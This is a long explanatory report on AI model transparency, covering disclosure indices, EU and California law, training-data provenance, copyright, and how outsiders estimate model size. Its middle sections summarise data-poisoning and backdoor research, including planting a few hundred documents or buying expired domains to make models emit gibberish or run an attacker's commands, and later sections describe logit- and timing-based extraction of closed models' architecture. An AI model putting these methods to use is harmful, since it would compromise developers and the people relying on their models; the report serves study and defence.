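| Quantization | The numerical precision at which the main sales channels run the model | 7 |

Wan and colleagues give the counts for dependencies, overlap and change logs. The count for versioning assumes that only the six companies they name lack a protocol. The other two counts come from subtraction. The companies earned 20 points on the four indicators about the model's makeup. Three of those indicators account for 14 points, which leaves 6 for basic properties. The companies earned 72 points on the eight indicators about release. Seven of those account for 65 points, which leaves 7 for quantization.

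Six companies disclose their models' basic properties, such as size. Five of them release open weights, so customers could have counted the parameters themselves. The sixth, Writer, is the only one of the eight developers of closed models to disclose these properties.

The results for change logs are much better, with every company in the index publishing some record of changes. This is the kind of information that the sepsis vendor in the hospital example lacked. But the indicator only requires that a log exists. A log can leave out small updates, and customers may see an entry only after the change has reached them. A vendor also has to know which version it is using, and six companies publish no versioning protocol to help it find out.

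Quantization means storing a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory and money. Two cloud services could sell the same model under the same name at different precisions, and customers of about half of the companies could not tell from public documents which precision they were getting. No company discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests, which makes the published test results harder to interpret.

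### What European law requires

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The main disclosure duties are in Article 53, which gives different information to different people:

| Duty | Who receives the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, number of parameters, training methods, origin and selection of the data, computing power, known or estimated energy use |
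| Documentation for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Providers who integrate the model into their own AI systems | Intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, license, type and origin of the training data |
| Summary of training content | The public | The main sources of training data, set out according to a European Commission template |

Both annexes list the number of parameters, so a developer must disclose it to regulators who ask and to companies that build on the model, but not to the public. Under Article 53, the duty to those companies doesn't override the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information, so a developer that considers its model's size a secret could argue that it doesn't have to tell them.

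If the insurer and its suppliers operated in the EU, the vendor could ask the laboratory for the Annex XII documentation, because the vendor builds the claims tool. The insurer only uses the finished tool, so it has no such right. To get the documentation, it would need a clause in its contract with the vendor, but the vendor might have agreed to keep the documentation confidential in order to receive it.

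Different rules can apply to the vendor's open-weight fallback. Article 53 exempts a developer from both kinds of documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. Even an exempt developer must publish the summary of training content.

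The Commission issued its template for that summary in July 2025. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and describe their licensed data, user data and synthetic data (text that other models generated). For web-crawled material, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content or, for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. They need only give the size of the dataset as a broad range. A reader of the summary can learn that a model's training data included a given website, but not which of its pages.

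The Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Wan and colleagues, penalties became possible on August 2, 2026, so the power is only two months old and there is little evidence to judge it by. Developers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

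Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts wrote. When Wan and colleagues finished their paper, seven of the companies in the index had signed the whole Code and xAI had signed part of it. Those eight scored an average of 11.2 points higher on the index than the five that had not signed. The Code probably didn't cause the gap, because it appeared midway through the team's work. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the Code.

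Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little public disclosure from developers. But they expect the training summary to raise scores in future editions, and they matched their data indicators to the Commission's categories so that the effect would show.

### What California requires

California's AB 2013 deals only with training data, but everything it requires is public. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians has had to post documentation about its training data on a website. The law reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022. The documentation must contain a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including:

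- their sources or owners, and roughly how many data points they contain;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, and systems built for national defense and supplied only to federal bodies. It treats fine-tuning that materially changes a system as a new release, so a vendor that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers the result to Californians could have its own duty to publish. The vendor would first have to find out what it can about the original developer's data.

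AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it, so enforcement would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices. The phrase "high-level summary" is also vague. Until a court decides how much detail is enough, a developer that writes "publicly available internet data" and one that lists its main sources might both claim to have complied.

Neither law requires developers to disclose train-test overlap or quantization, or to give customers a fixed period of notice before a model changes. Deployers who want these have to get them by contract.

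### The case for secrecy

Companies gave the index team various reasons for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with a standard statement about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave more specific reasons, and its most developed argument is that separate disclosures can together reveal trade secrets. A competitor who knows the amount of computation used for training, the number of parameters, the architecture and the rough composition of the data can work out much of the developer's approach. This argument is reasonable, since each fact narrows the possibilities for the others, and it explains why a company might refuse to disclose a number that looks trivial on its own.

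Copyright also gives developers a strong reason to keep quiet about their training data. A developer that lists its sources gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a model's risks can likewise increase a company's liability to customers who suffer harm. Deployers, however, have a reason to ask about training data, because a lawsuit over it could disrupt a service they rely on.

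Disclosure can also help attackers. Google cites data poisoning, in which someone plants material in training data to teach the model behavior its developer did not intend. An attacker who knows which websites a developer crawls knows where to plant it. Google also argues that technical details could help people reverse-engineer a model and find its weaknesses.

How much secrecy these reasons justify depends on how detailed the information is. Eight of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclose how they protect their weights from theft, although those two cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues argue that a company can describe such measures in general terms with little or no loss of security. The same should be true of training data, because an attacker would learn much less from the name of a large public dataset than from a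 schedule of the pages the crawler will visit next week.

Wan and colleagues also conclude from the spread of scores that companies largely choose how transparent to be. For every large group of indicators about a model's inputs, at least one company scored zero and another scored at least 90%, so market conditions neither force nor prevent disclosure. The conclusion is reasonable, but companies face different conditions when making that choice. Google has more valuable methods to protect than Writer does and is a bigger target for lawsuits.

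### Disclosure to customers, auditors and regulators

A developer can give a fact to the people who need it without publishing it. The EU AI Act already takes this approach to parameter counts, and it would also suit several of the facts that developers most want to protect.

Developers could disclose useful information without making every detail public. To measure train-test overlap, an auditor could search the training data for the questions in a well-known test and report only the percentage it found. Customers would know how far to trust the test score, and no competitor would see the data. A regulator could receive details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging in public, much as financial supervisors already keep registers of the technology suppliers that banks depend on. A customer could receive the version history and the names of the underlying models under a confidentiality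 agreement, perhaps in a voluntary bill of materials.

Private disclosure also has weaknesses. A developer will probably tell its customers less than it would tell a regulator, because a secret shared with thousands of customers will soon leak. Small customers may not have the bargaining power to get any information. An auditor whom the developer pays has a reason to be lenient, and what a regulator learns in confidence may never reach the deployer whose system is failing. Public disclosure lets buyers compare models before signing a contract and lets independent researchers find mistakes that the developer's customers would have missed.

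The arguments for secrecy are strongest for details of data, architecture and computing power, and weak for much of what the insurer needs to trace a failure. For example, if the laboratory tells the vendor that it will replace the model on the first of next month, a competitor who sees the message learns almost nothing about how the new model works.

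## What can go wrong when training data cannot be traced?

Developers disclose less about their training data than about almost anything else, and some could not fully account for it if they tried. The record of where a text came from can be lost long before training begins. This becomes a problem when someone has planted material in the data, or when a court rules that the developer had no right to copy some of the text, because the developer then has to find that material and undo its effects.

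### How data reaches a model

Developers get their data by five main routes, and the record of origin can break on each of them.

| Route | How the data arrives | Where the record can break |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled | Software downloads public web pages | The record names the website but not the person who wrote the text |
| Licensed | A publisher or data broker sells access | The contract names the seller, who may have compiled the material from others |
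| User-supplied | Customers type or upload it | Users paste in text that belongs to other people |
| Commissioned | Contractors write or rate answers | The developer may know the agency but not the worker, or whether the worker used a chatbot |
| Synthetic | Another model writes or rewrites it | The new text does not show which texts the model drew on |

Much of the crawled text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. Before training, software extracts the plain text from each page and throws out documents that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. The developer also removes duplicates, may have a model rewrite some of the text, and mixes the sources in chosen proportions.

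*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated how readers' comments pass through these steps, using the filters that the Allen Institute for AI built for Olmo 3. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed all the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so about 130 of every 100,000 pages would enter the training data with an inserted comment. This may be an overestimate, because the simulation ignored the spam protection that many websites use.

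The filters evaluate whole documents and don't separate an article from the comments below it. A developer who kept every web address would therefore know who published each page but not who wrote a particular sentence. Rewriting makes the text even harder to trace. When Graf and colleagues tested it, about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted survived in substance, but a search for the original wording could miss them.

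### Missing and mistaken licenses

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers, has tried to reconstruct some of these records. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the group's first audit, traced 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, so the audit doesn't cover the much larger web crawls used in pretraining. The auditors noted the license that GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code each gave for a dataset. They then looked for a license that the dataset's creators had attached to the data rather than to the accompanying code.

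The three websites gave no license for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The auditors cut this to 31% by reading the papers and repositories. Much of the missing information therefore existed, but not where a user would look for it.

Many of the licenses that the websites did give were wrong. Hugging Face listed a license for 569 datasets, but 309 of these (54%) are in a different category of permitted use in the auditors' table. For 175 of the 309, the auditors could find no license from the authors, so the label might have been right but could not be confirmed. The more serious errors were in 122 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use although their authors had restricted them to non-commercial or academic work. The auditors think that uploaders often mistook the license on the code for a license on the data.

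The count of restricted datasets depends partly on how the auditors treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. The auditors counted these terms as a non-commercial license but acknowledged that the terms may not bind people who got the data from someone else.

The original sources of the text were also hard to establish. Developers combine datasets into collections and then combine those collections, often citing only the most recent one. Volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to find where the text first came from, and for 7% of the datasets they could trace it only to an undisclosed part of the web.

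### Withdrawn consent

Permission can change after a developer has collected the data. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the initiative's later study, used archived copies to track these files and the sites' terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. It covered 14,000 web domains behind three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources of text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample.

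In mid-2023, robots.txt files fully blocked AI crawlers from about 1% of the text in the three sets, and by April 2024 from 5% to 7%. For the largest sources, the share rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, especially among news sites. A text counts as blocked if its website blocks at least one of the organizations on the team's list, which includes nonprofit archives, so other developers might still be allowed to crawl it. In the largest C4 sources, OpenAI's crawlers were blocked from 25.9% of the text and Meta's from 4.1%. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4 and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

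C4 was collected in April 2019, so a website that blocked crawlers in 2024 did not remove its pages from the dataset. Robots.txt, the file websites use to tell crawlers what to avoid, is also not legally enforceable. A developer who wants to respect a withdrawal needs to know the domain and collection date of every document, and a dataset that several organizations have copied and modified may lack both. The figures on blocking are now more than two years old. If the trend has continued and developers comply, the training data for their newer models will include fewer recent news articles, and customers may not know which sources are missing.

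### Planted documents

Many experiments on data poisoning use a backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed how outsiders could insert material into ten popular datasets. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. Anyone who buys a listed domain after it expires can change what developers later download. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), puts the cost of controlling 0.01% of one large image dataset this way at about $60. The 2023 paper reported no known real attack on a web-scale dataset. Its recommendations included checking each download against a hash of the original file. Without a hash, a web address is a weak record of provenance because its content can change after it is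 listed.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether large models are safer because they train on more clean text, which could dilute anything harmful. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the training data, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

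Planting 100 documents did not create a backdoor, but planting 250 did at every model size. Those 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

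The result has clear limits, since gibberish is a simple behavior to learn and the models didn't go through post-training. Olmo 3's pretraining also used more than 20 times as much text as the largest run in this study. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly faded as the team continued training on clean text.

### Does the finding hold up?

Later experiments support the general danger, but not the idea that it takes a fixed number of documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behavior, running an attacker's program on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them planted, then post-trained the models on clean data. When the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, the largest model issued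 the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

With a rarer trigger and 2,500 planted documents, ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, though this was measured in a single run. A few hundred documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish but not enough to make it reliably take a complicated action.

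It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted claims that favored one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.1% of the text was planted, base models of every size shifted about 19 to 21 percentage points toward the favored company. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the shift and the largest kept 2.6. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models kept more of what they had learned. The two teams planted different behaviors and used different post-training, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

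Whether clean post-training disables a backdoor seems to depend on what the training teaches. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on pairs of better and worse answers disabled a backdoor that made models obey harmful requests. Hu and colleagues used similar safety data and found almost no effect on their backdoor. A likely reason is that the safety data taught models to refuse harmful requests, which countered the first backdoor but had little to do with the second.

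The strongest challenge to the near-constant number comes from fine-tuning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden bias in favor of a country, politician or religion. Planting 2,000 examples among 5,000 worked as well as planting 4,000 among 10,000, so the attack depended on the percentage of planted examples rather than their number. The data also looked harmless. The team tried 11 ways of cleaning it, including telling another model exactly how the attack worked and asking it to remove suspicious examples, but none reliably stopped the attack. If reading a dataset can't show that it is safe, knowing who made it becomes more valuable.

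Clean data can make planted data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 requests for the name of a bird, each from a user called Michael and each answered with a name that fell out of use after the 19th century. When "Michael" later asked about other subjects, the model answered in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from users called James and Alice, answered with current bird names, and the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%. Their explanation is that the first dataset left it unclear whether the old-fashioned answers went with birds or with Michael, and the clean examples showed that they went with Michael. An auditor who tested only the suspicious file would have seen little of this effect.

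Accidental contamination, by contrast, lowers a model's general quality without creating a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality roughly follows *Cεᵃ*, where *ε* is the share of bad text and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Cutting the bad text to a tenth would reduce the damage a hundredfold if *a* were 2, as simple theory predicts, but only about threefold if *a* were 0.5. The fitted values of *a* were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. The study did not test backdoors, so it is not evidence for or against the findings of Souly and colleagues.

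Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor, because an attacker's trigger would probably not appear in any of the insurer's 3,000 settled claims. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored within one point of the clean models on standard tests. But these are all laboratory results, and none shows that a backdoor has caused a loss in a deployed system.

### Why a bad ingredient is hard to recall

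A training document's effect is spread across a finished model's parameters, so a developer cannot find and replace it as a manufacturer would a faulty part. Each training step slightly changes a great many parameters, and every later step starts from the changed values. Subtracting the change that one document made would therefore not produce the model that would have existed without it.

The dependable remedy is to restart from a copy of the model saved before the document entered training and repeat everything after that point. This may be fairly cheap if the document arrived during fine-tuning. If it arrived early in pretraining, the developer has to repeat most of the work, which would cost millions of dollars for a model like the larger Olmo 3 and far more for a leading one. The developer also has to know when the document entered, so although good records don't prevent the problem,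 they can save a great deal of money.

"Machine unlearning" is an attempt to avoid retraining. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a version for models that summarize text. A defender who has the fine-tuning data uses software to look for examples with an unusually strong influence on the model, then runs training in reverse on those examples, raising the loss instead of lowering it. If the defender has only the finished model, they can look for signs of poisoning in the model's behavior but have no examples to reverse.

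Unlearning works only as well as the search for bad examples, and Clarke and colleagues' work on bird names shows that an example's influence can depend on the rest of the data. Raising the loss on those examples can also damage what the model learned from similar but harmless text. Even if the model stops reproducing the listed examples, the unwanted behavior might return in response to a phrase that nobody tested.

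The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded, including the one the insurer's vendor keeps as a fallback.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Training data that cannot be traced may also include text that the developer had no right to copy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of Claude for copying their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent, and that scanning print books Anthropic had bought was also fair use. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies the company had downloaded to build a permanent library.

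Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. US law sets damages at $750 to $150,000 per infringed work, with the maximum reserved for willful infringement. Damages for 500,000 works could therefore have ranged from $375 million to $75 billion, which helps explain why the company settled after winning on the question of training. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to withdraw or retrain a model.

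The ruling depended on how Anthropic got each copy. A bought book and a pirated one can contain the same words, so nobody could have told the lawful copies from the unlawful ones by reading the text or testing the model. That required a record of where each copy came from. The ruling comes from a trial court, and the parties settled before an appeal, so other courts are free to disagree.

A private settlement is an operational loss under the Basel definition, but this one fell on the developer, not its customers. A deployer is more likely to suffer indirectly, if a court restricts a model the deployer relies on or the provider raises prices to cover its costs. A contract can shift some of this risk to the provider by requiring it to pay for copyright claims. The provider can agree to this without revealing its sources, but the agreement protects the deployer only as far as the provider can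 pay.

### Tracing outputs to open data

When the training data is public, anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a model's output with the trillions of tokens the model was trained on. The tool uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. Because the index is sorted, each comparison halves the part left to search, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons. The tool picks out the longest word-for-word matches and ranks the documents that contain them by relevance.

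Small changes can defeat tracing that relies on exact matches. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in code snippets and searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method, because every new name broke the match.

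A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the output. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on a model's answers to moral questions. Of the matched text, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, a user of such a tool would learn little about the decision, which is the part of the answer that matters most.

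Other methods look for the training texts that caused an output. *TRAK* (2023) reports a test in which researchers fine-tune a model on a set of texts and select the facts that it gets right only after this training. An attribution method then has to identify the texts that taught the model those facts. Such a method comes closer to what an investigator wants to know, but it requires access to the laboratory's model and its training data, which the insurer doesn't have.

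Exact search is most useful once somebody has identified a trigger or a false claim. If the training data is open, a developer can then find every document containing the phrase, see where the documents came from, and work out which training stages they affected.

### Testing for membership in closed data

When training data is closed, outsiders can investigate it only by querying the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes two ways to do this: membership inference, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, and training-data extraction, which gets the model to reproduce text it has memorized. Extraction works best for passages that are rare or that appeared many times in the data.

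A simple membership test measures how much probability the model assigns to the words of a text. Unusually high probabilities may mean that the text was in the training data, but the text might also be full of common phrases, or the training data might have included a quotation from it or a near copy. Even a fairly accurate test can mislead if few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose a test catches 60% of the texts that were used and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. An investigator who checks 100,000 documents, of which 100 were used, will get 60 correct flags and 999 false ones.

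Extracting text from a model can provide stronger evidence. If a model reproduces several pages of an obscure novel, that text was almost certainly in its training data. But it could have come from a licensed copy, a pirated one or a fan's website, and the source was decisive in *Bartz*. Failure to reproduce the novel proves very little, because models don't memorize most of their training data.

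A publisher can prepare better evidence by hiding a random string of characters in its pages and keeping 999 similar strings private. If a model later assigns the published string a higher probability than all the others, this would happen by chance 1 time in 1,000. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many services withhold. It does not work for text already in circulation or if the developer's filters remove the string.

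### Would a list of sources have helped?

A list of sources would not have exposed any of the planted documents in these experiments. An entry for "Common Crawl" covers billions of pages, and 250 planted documents could be anywhere among them. The EU's summary of training content is more detailed, but it names only the top domains, and a planted comment could appear on a reputable one. Graf and colleagues add that developers who release their data and filters make it easier to design text that passes those filters.

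The objection is therefore right about detection, but a list can still help after tampering is discovered. If researchers announce that someone has tampered with a dataset, a developer with a list can immediately check whether it used that dataset, and a deployer can ask the developer. Software inventories helped in the same way with the Log4Shell vulnerability. But nearly every developer would answer yes for a dataset as widely used as Common Crawl, so a deployer would need to ask about a particular version or set of pages to get a useful answer.

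Developers need internal records to detect planted text better. Graf and colleagues suggest treating readers' comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot additions. A developer could do all of this without publishing anything. A customer could ask an auditor to confirm that the developer had done it, though some planted text would probably still get through.

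For that reason, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what a model can do, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky commands. The insurer's $5,000 limit on payments without an adjuster's signature would prevent a backdoored model from paying a single large claim, but not from approving hundreds of small ones.

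## What does a parameter count reveal, and can outsiders estimate it?

Most developers of closed models do not disclose their models' size. Size is one number, or two for some designs, so it is a much simpler fact than the origin of trillions of tokens of training data. A deployer can use it to work out fairly exactly what hardware the model needs, but it is less clear what else they can learn from it.

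### Memory and computation

A machine that runs a model has to hold all the parameters in memory, so the memory it needs is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits, a common precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes.

To produce a token, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by another number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about two operations per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which becomes significant when the text is very long.

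A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead. Some of their layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, known as experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Only the chosen experts run, but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. The total parameter count therefore determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count, the number of parameters used for each token, determines how much computation it needs.

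Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released as a preview on October 6, 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model. Gerke, in *Large 4*, reports one trillion parameters, about 49 billion of them active. If the exact total is 1.05 trillion, the sums are:

- memory at 16 bits: 1.05 trillion × 2 bytes ≈ 2.1 terabytes
- computation: 49 billion × 2 ≈ 98 billion operations per token

A dense model of the same total size would need about 2.1 trillion operations per token, 21 times as many.

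Even for this open-weight model, the published figures are slightly imprecise. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) also gives a round trillion parameters. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, written after the company released the weights later in October, puts the active parameters at 52 billion, which would mean 104 billion operations. Mistral's documentation page lists the model's price but not its size.

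Quantization reduces the memory needed. At 4 bits each, 1.05 trillion parameters should take about 525 gigabytes. The file is about 610 gigabytes, according to Lautier, probably because such formats keep some parts at higher precision. Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-center processors to run it. Other people have compressed the model to 233 gigabytes, but Lautier found no public measurement of what it loses as a result.

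The previous model, Large 3, shows the same trade-off. Mistral reports that it has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The setup guide for vLLM, a program for running models, lists eight H200 processors at 8-bit precision or four of the newer B200s at 4-bit precision (*Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*).

### Size, capability and safety

A trillion parameters do not guarantee a good model. Lautier reports that the preview version of Large 4 scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can finish tasks by typing commands into a computer. After three more weeks of reinforcement learning, the model scored 41%, though its total size was still a trillion parameters. It ranked only fifth among open-weight models on a general index of model intelligence.

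Comparisons across years are even less reliable. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites the "Densing Law", a finding that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Li adds that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. These claims are inconsistent, because doubling every 3.5 months would increase capability per parameter more than a thousandfold in three years, not tenfold. But even a tenfold gain makes size a poor way to compare an old model with a new one.

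Size does predict how many obscure facts a model knows. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can only recall the year a small museum opened if that year is stored in its parameters. Across 100 open-weight models, Li found that the number of such facts a model of a given size could recall had not measurably increased over time. This matters for a tool that answers general-knowledge questions from memory, but less for the insurer's tool, which gets its facts from the claim and the policy.

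The parameter count is also a poor guide to safety. How readily a model refuses harmful requests depends largely on its post-training, which needn't change the number of parameters. Experiments conflict on whether larger models are more resistant to data poisoning.

### The end of disclosure

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, 175 billion parameters. Three years later, its report on GPT-4 left out the size, along with the hardware, the training method and how it built the dataset. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's stated reasons, which were competition and safety. Google also withheld the size of its PaLM 2 model in 2023.

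Outsiders then tried to estimate parameter counts from prices and speeds. If they know the hardware and how fast a service produces tokens, they can use the two-operations rule to make a rough estimate of the number of active parameters. But they usually have to guess the hardware, as well as how many customers' requests the provider processes together. Li puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of two or more. The methods below use the model's own outputs instead.

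### Estimating width from the outputs

A language model condenses the text it has read so far into a list of *d* numbers, the hidden state *h*. The length of the list, *d*, is the model's hidden dimension, or width. To turn this list into a prediction, the model multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has *d* columns and one row for every token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *Wh*

The result *z* contains a score, or logit, for each possible next token, which a further step converts into a probability. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while Meta's first Llama models had widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

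Every output is therefore a mixture of the same *d* columns of *W*. If *d* were 2, two different outputs would normally be enough to reconstruct all the others, even though each output is a list of 100,000 numbers. In general, a matrix whose columns are outputs has a rank (the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a mixture of the others) of at most *d*. An investigator can collect outputs until new ones stop increasing the rank, which then equals the width.

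Computers round numbers, so in practice the extra outputs are never perfect mixtures. The investigator instead measures how much each additional independent direction contributes and looks for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models, and for five of them the estimated number of dimensions was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

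Two teams independently applied the idea to closed models. The services they studied returned only the probabilities of a few top tokens, but also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. By combining these features, the teams could reconstruct the full list of logits. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the widths of five of its models. Three older ones, ada, babbage and babbage-002, were 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536 wide, and cost one or two dollars each to measure. The team also measured two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five results but asked the team not to publish the last two.

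Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of 4,096. They saw the singular values of its outputs drop sharply between the 4,600th and 4,650th, but guessed 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two. Errors in the collected data can only make a model look wider, and about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. This is plausible, but the estimate depends partly on assuming that the model follows the convention.

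The method depends on that single multiplication at the end of the model and on access to enough of the logits. A provider can defeat it by removing the feature that lets users adjust token scores, adding noise to the probabilities, changing the final layer, or adding dummy dimensions that make the model appear wider than it is. OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them, so the original attack is mainly of historical interest.

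### Why width does not fix the total

A model's width is only one of the quantities that determine its size. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, give a formula for a common dense design. With the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and ignoring some very small terms, it comes to

*P* ≈ 2*Vd* + 13*Ld*²

where *P* is the number of parameters, *V* the size of the vocabulary and *L* the number of layers. The first term covers the tables that translate tokens into numbers and back. The second covers the layers, each of which has about 2.5*d*² parameters for relating tokens to one another and 10.5*d*² in a "feed-forward" block that processes each token separately.

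A model with a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 128,000 and 32 layers would have about 8 billion parameters. Doubling the number of layers to 64 would bring the total to about 15 billion. Replacing each feed-forward block in the 32-layer model with eight experts would bring it to about 47 billion. An investigator who could measure only the width could not tell these three models apart.

Finlayson and colleagues note that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters. They infer that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had a similar number of *active* parameters, though its total could have been much higher.

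The formula also partly supports Google's argument about combined disclosures, since anyone who knows a model's width, depth and proportions can calculate its size.

### Estimating with restricted access

Providers responded to the 2024 attacks by revealing less, and Ellis and colleagues asked what an outsider could still learn. They assumed a service that reveals only the probability of each token it produces. They also used the service's response time, which a provider can't easily hide.

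The NightVision method first estimates the model's width. The rank argument still holds, although the investigator now sees only one entry of each output at a time. But with enough samples, some tokens appear for many inputs. The probabilities of those tokens for those inputs form a smaller table with no gaps, and its rank again indicates the width.

The response times then provide an estimate of the depth. For very long inputs, most of the work consists of relating every token to every other, so the time grows with the square of the input's length:

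*T* ≈ *βLℓ*²*d* + *α*

Here *T* is the response time, *ℓ* is the length of the input, and *α* and *β* are constants that the team fits using models whose depth it knows. Once the investigator has estimated *d*, only *L* is unknown. A formula like the one above then converts width and depth into a parameter count.

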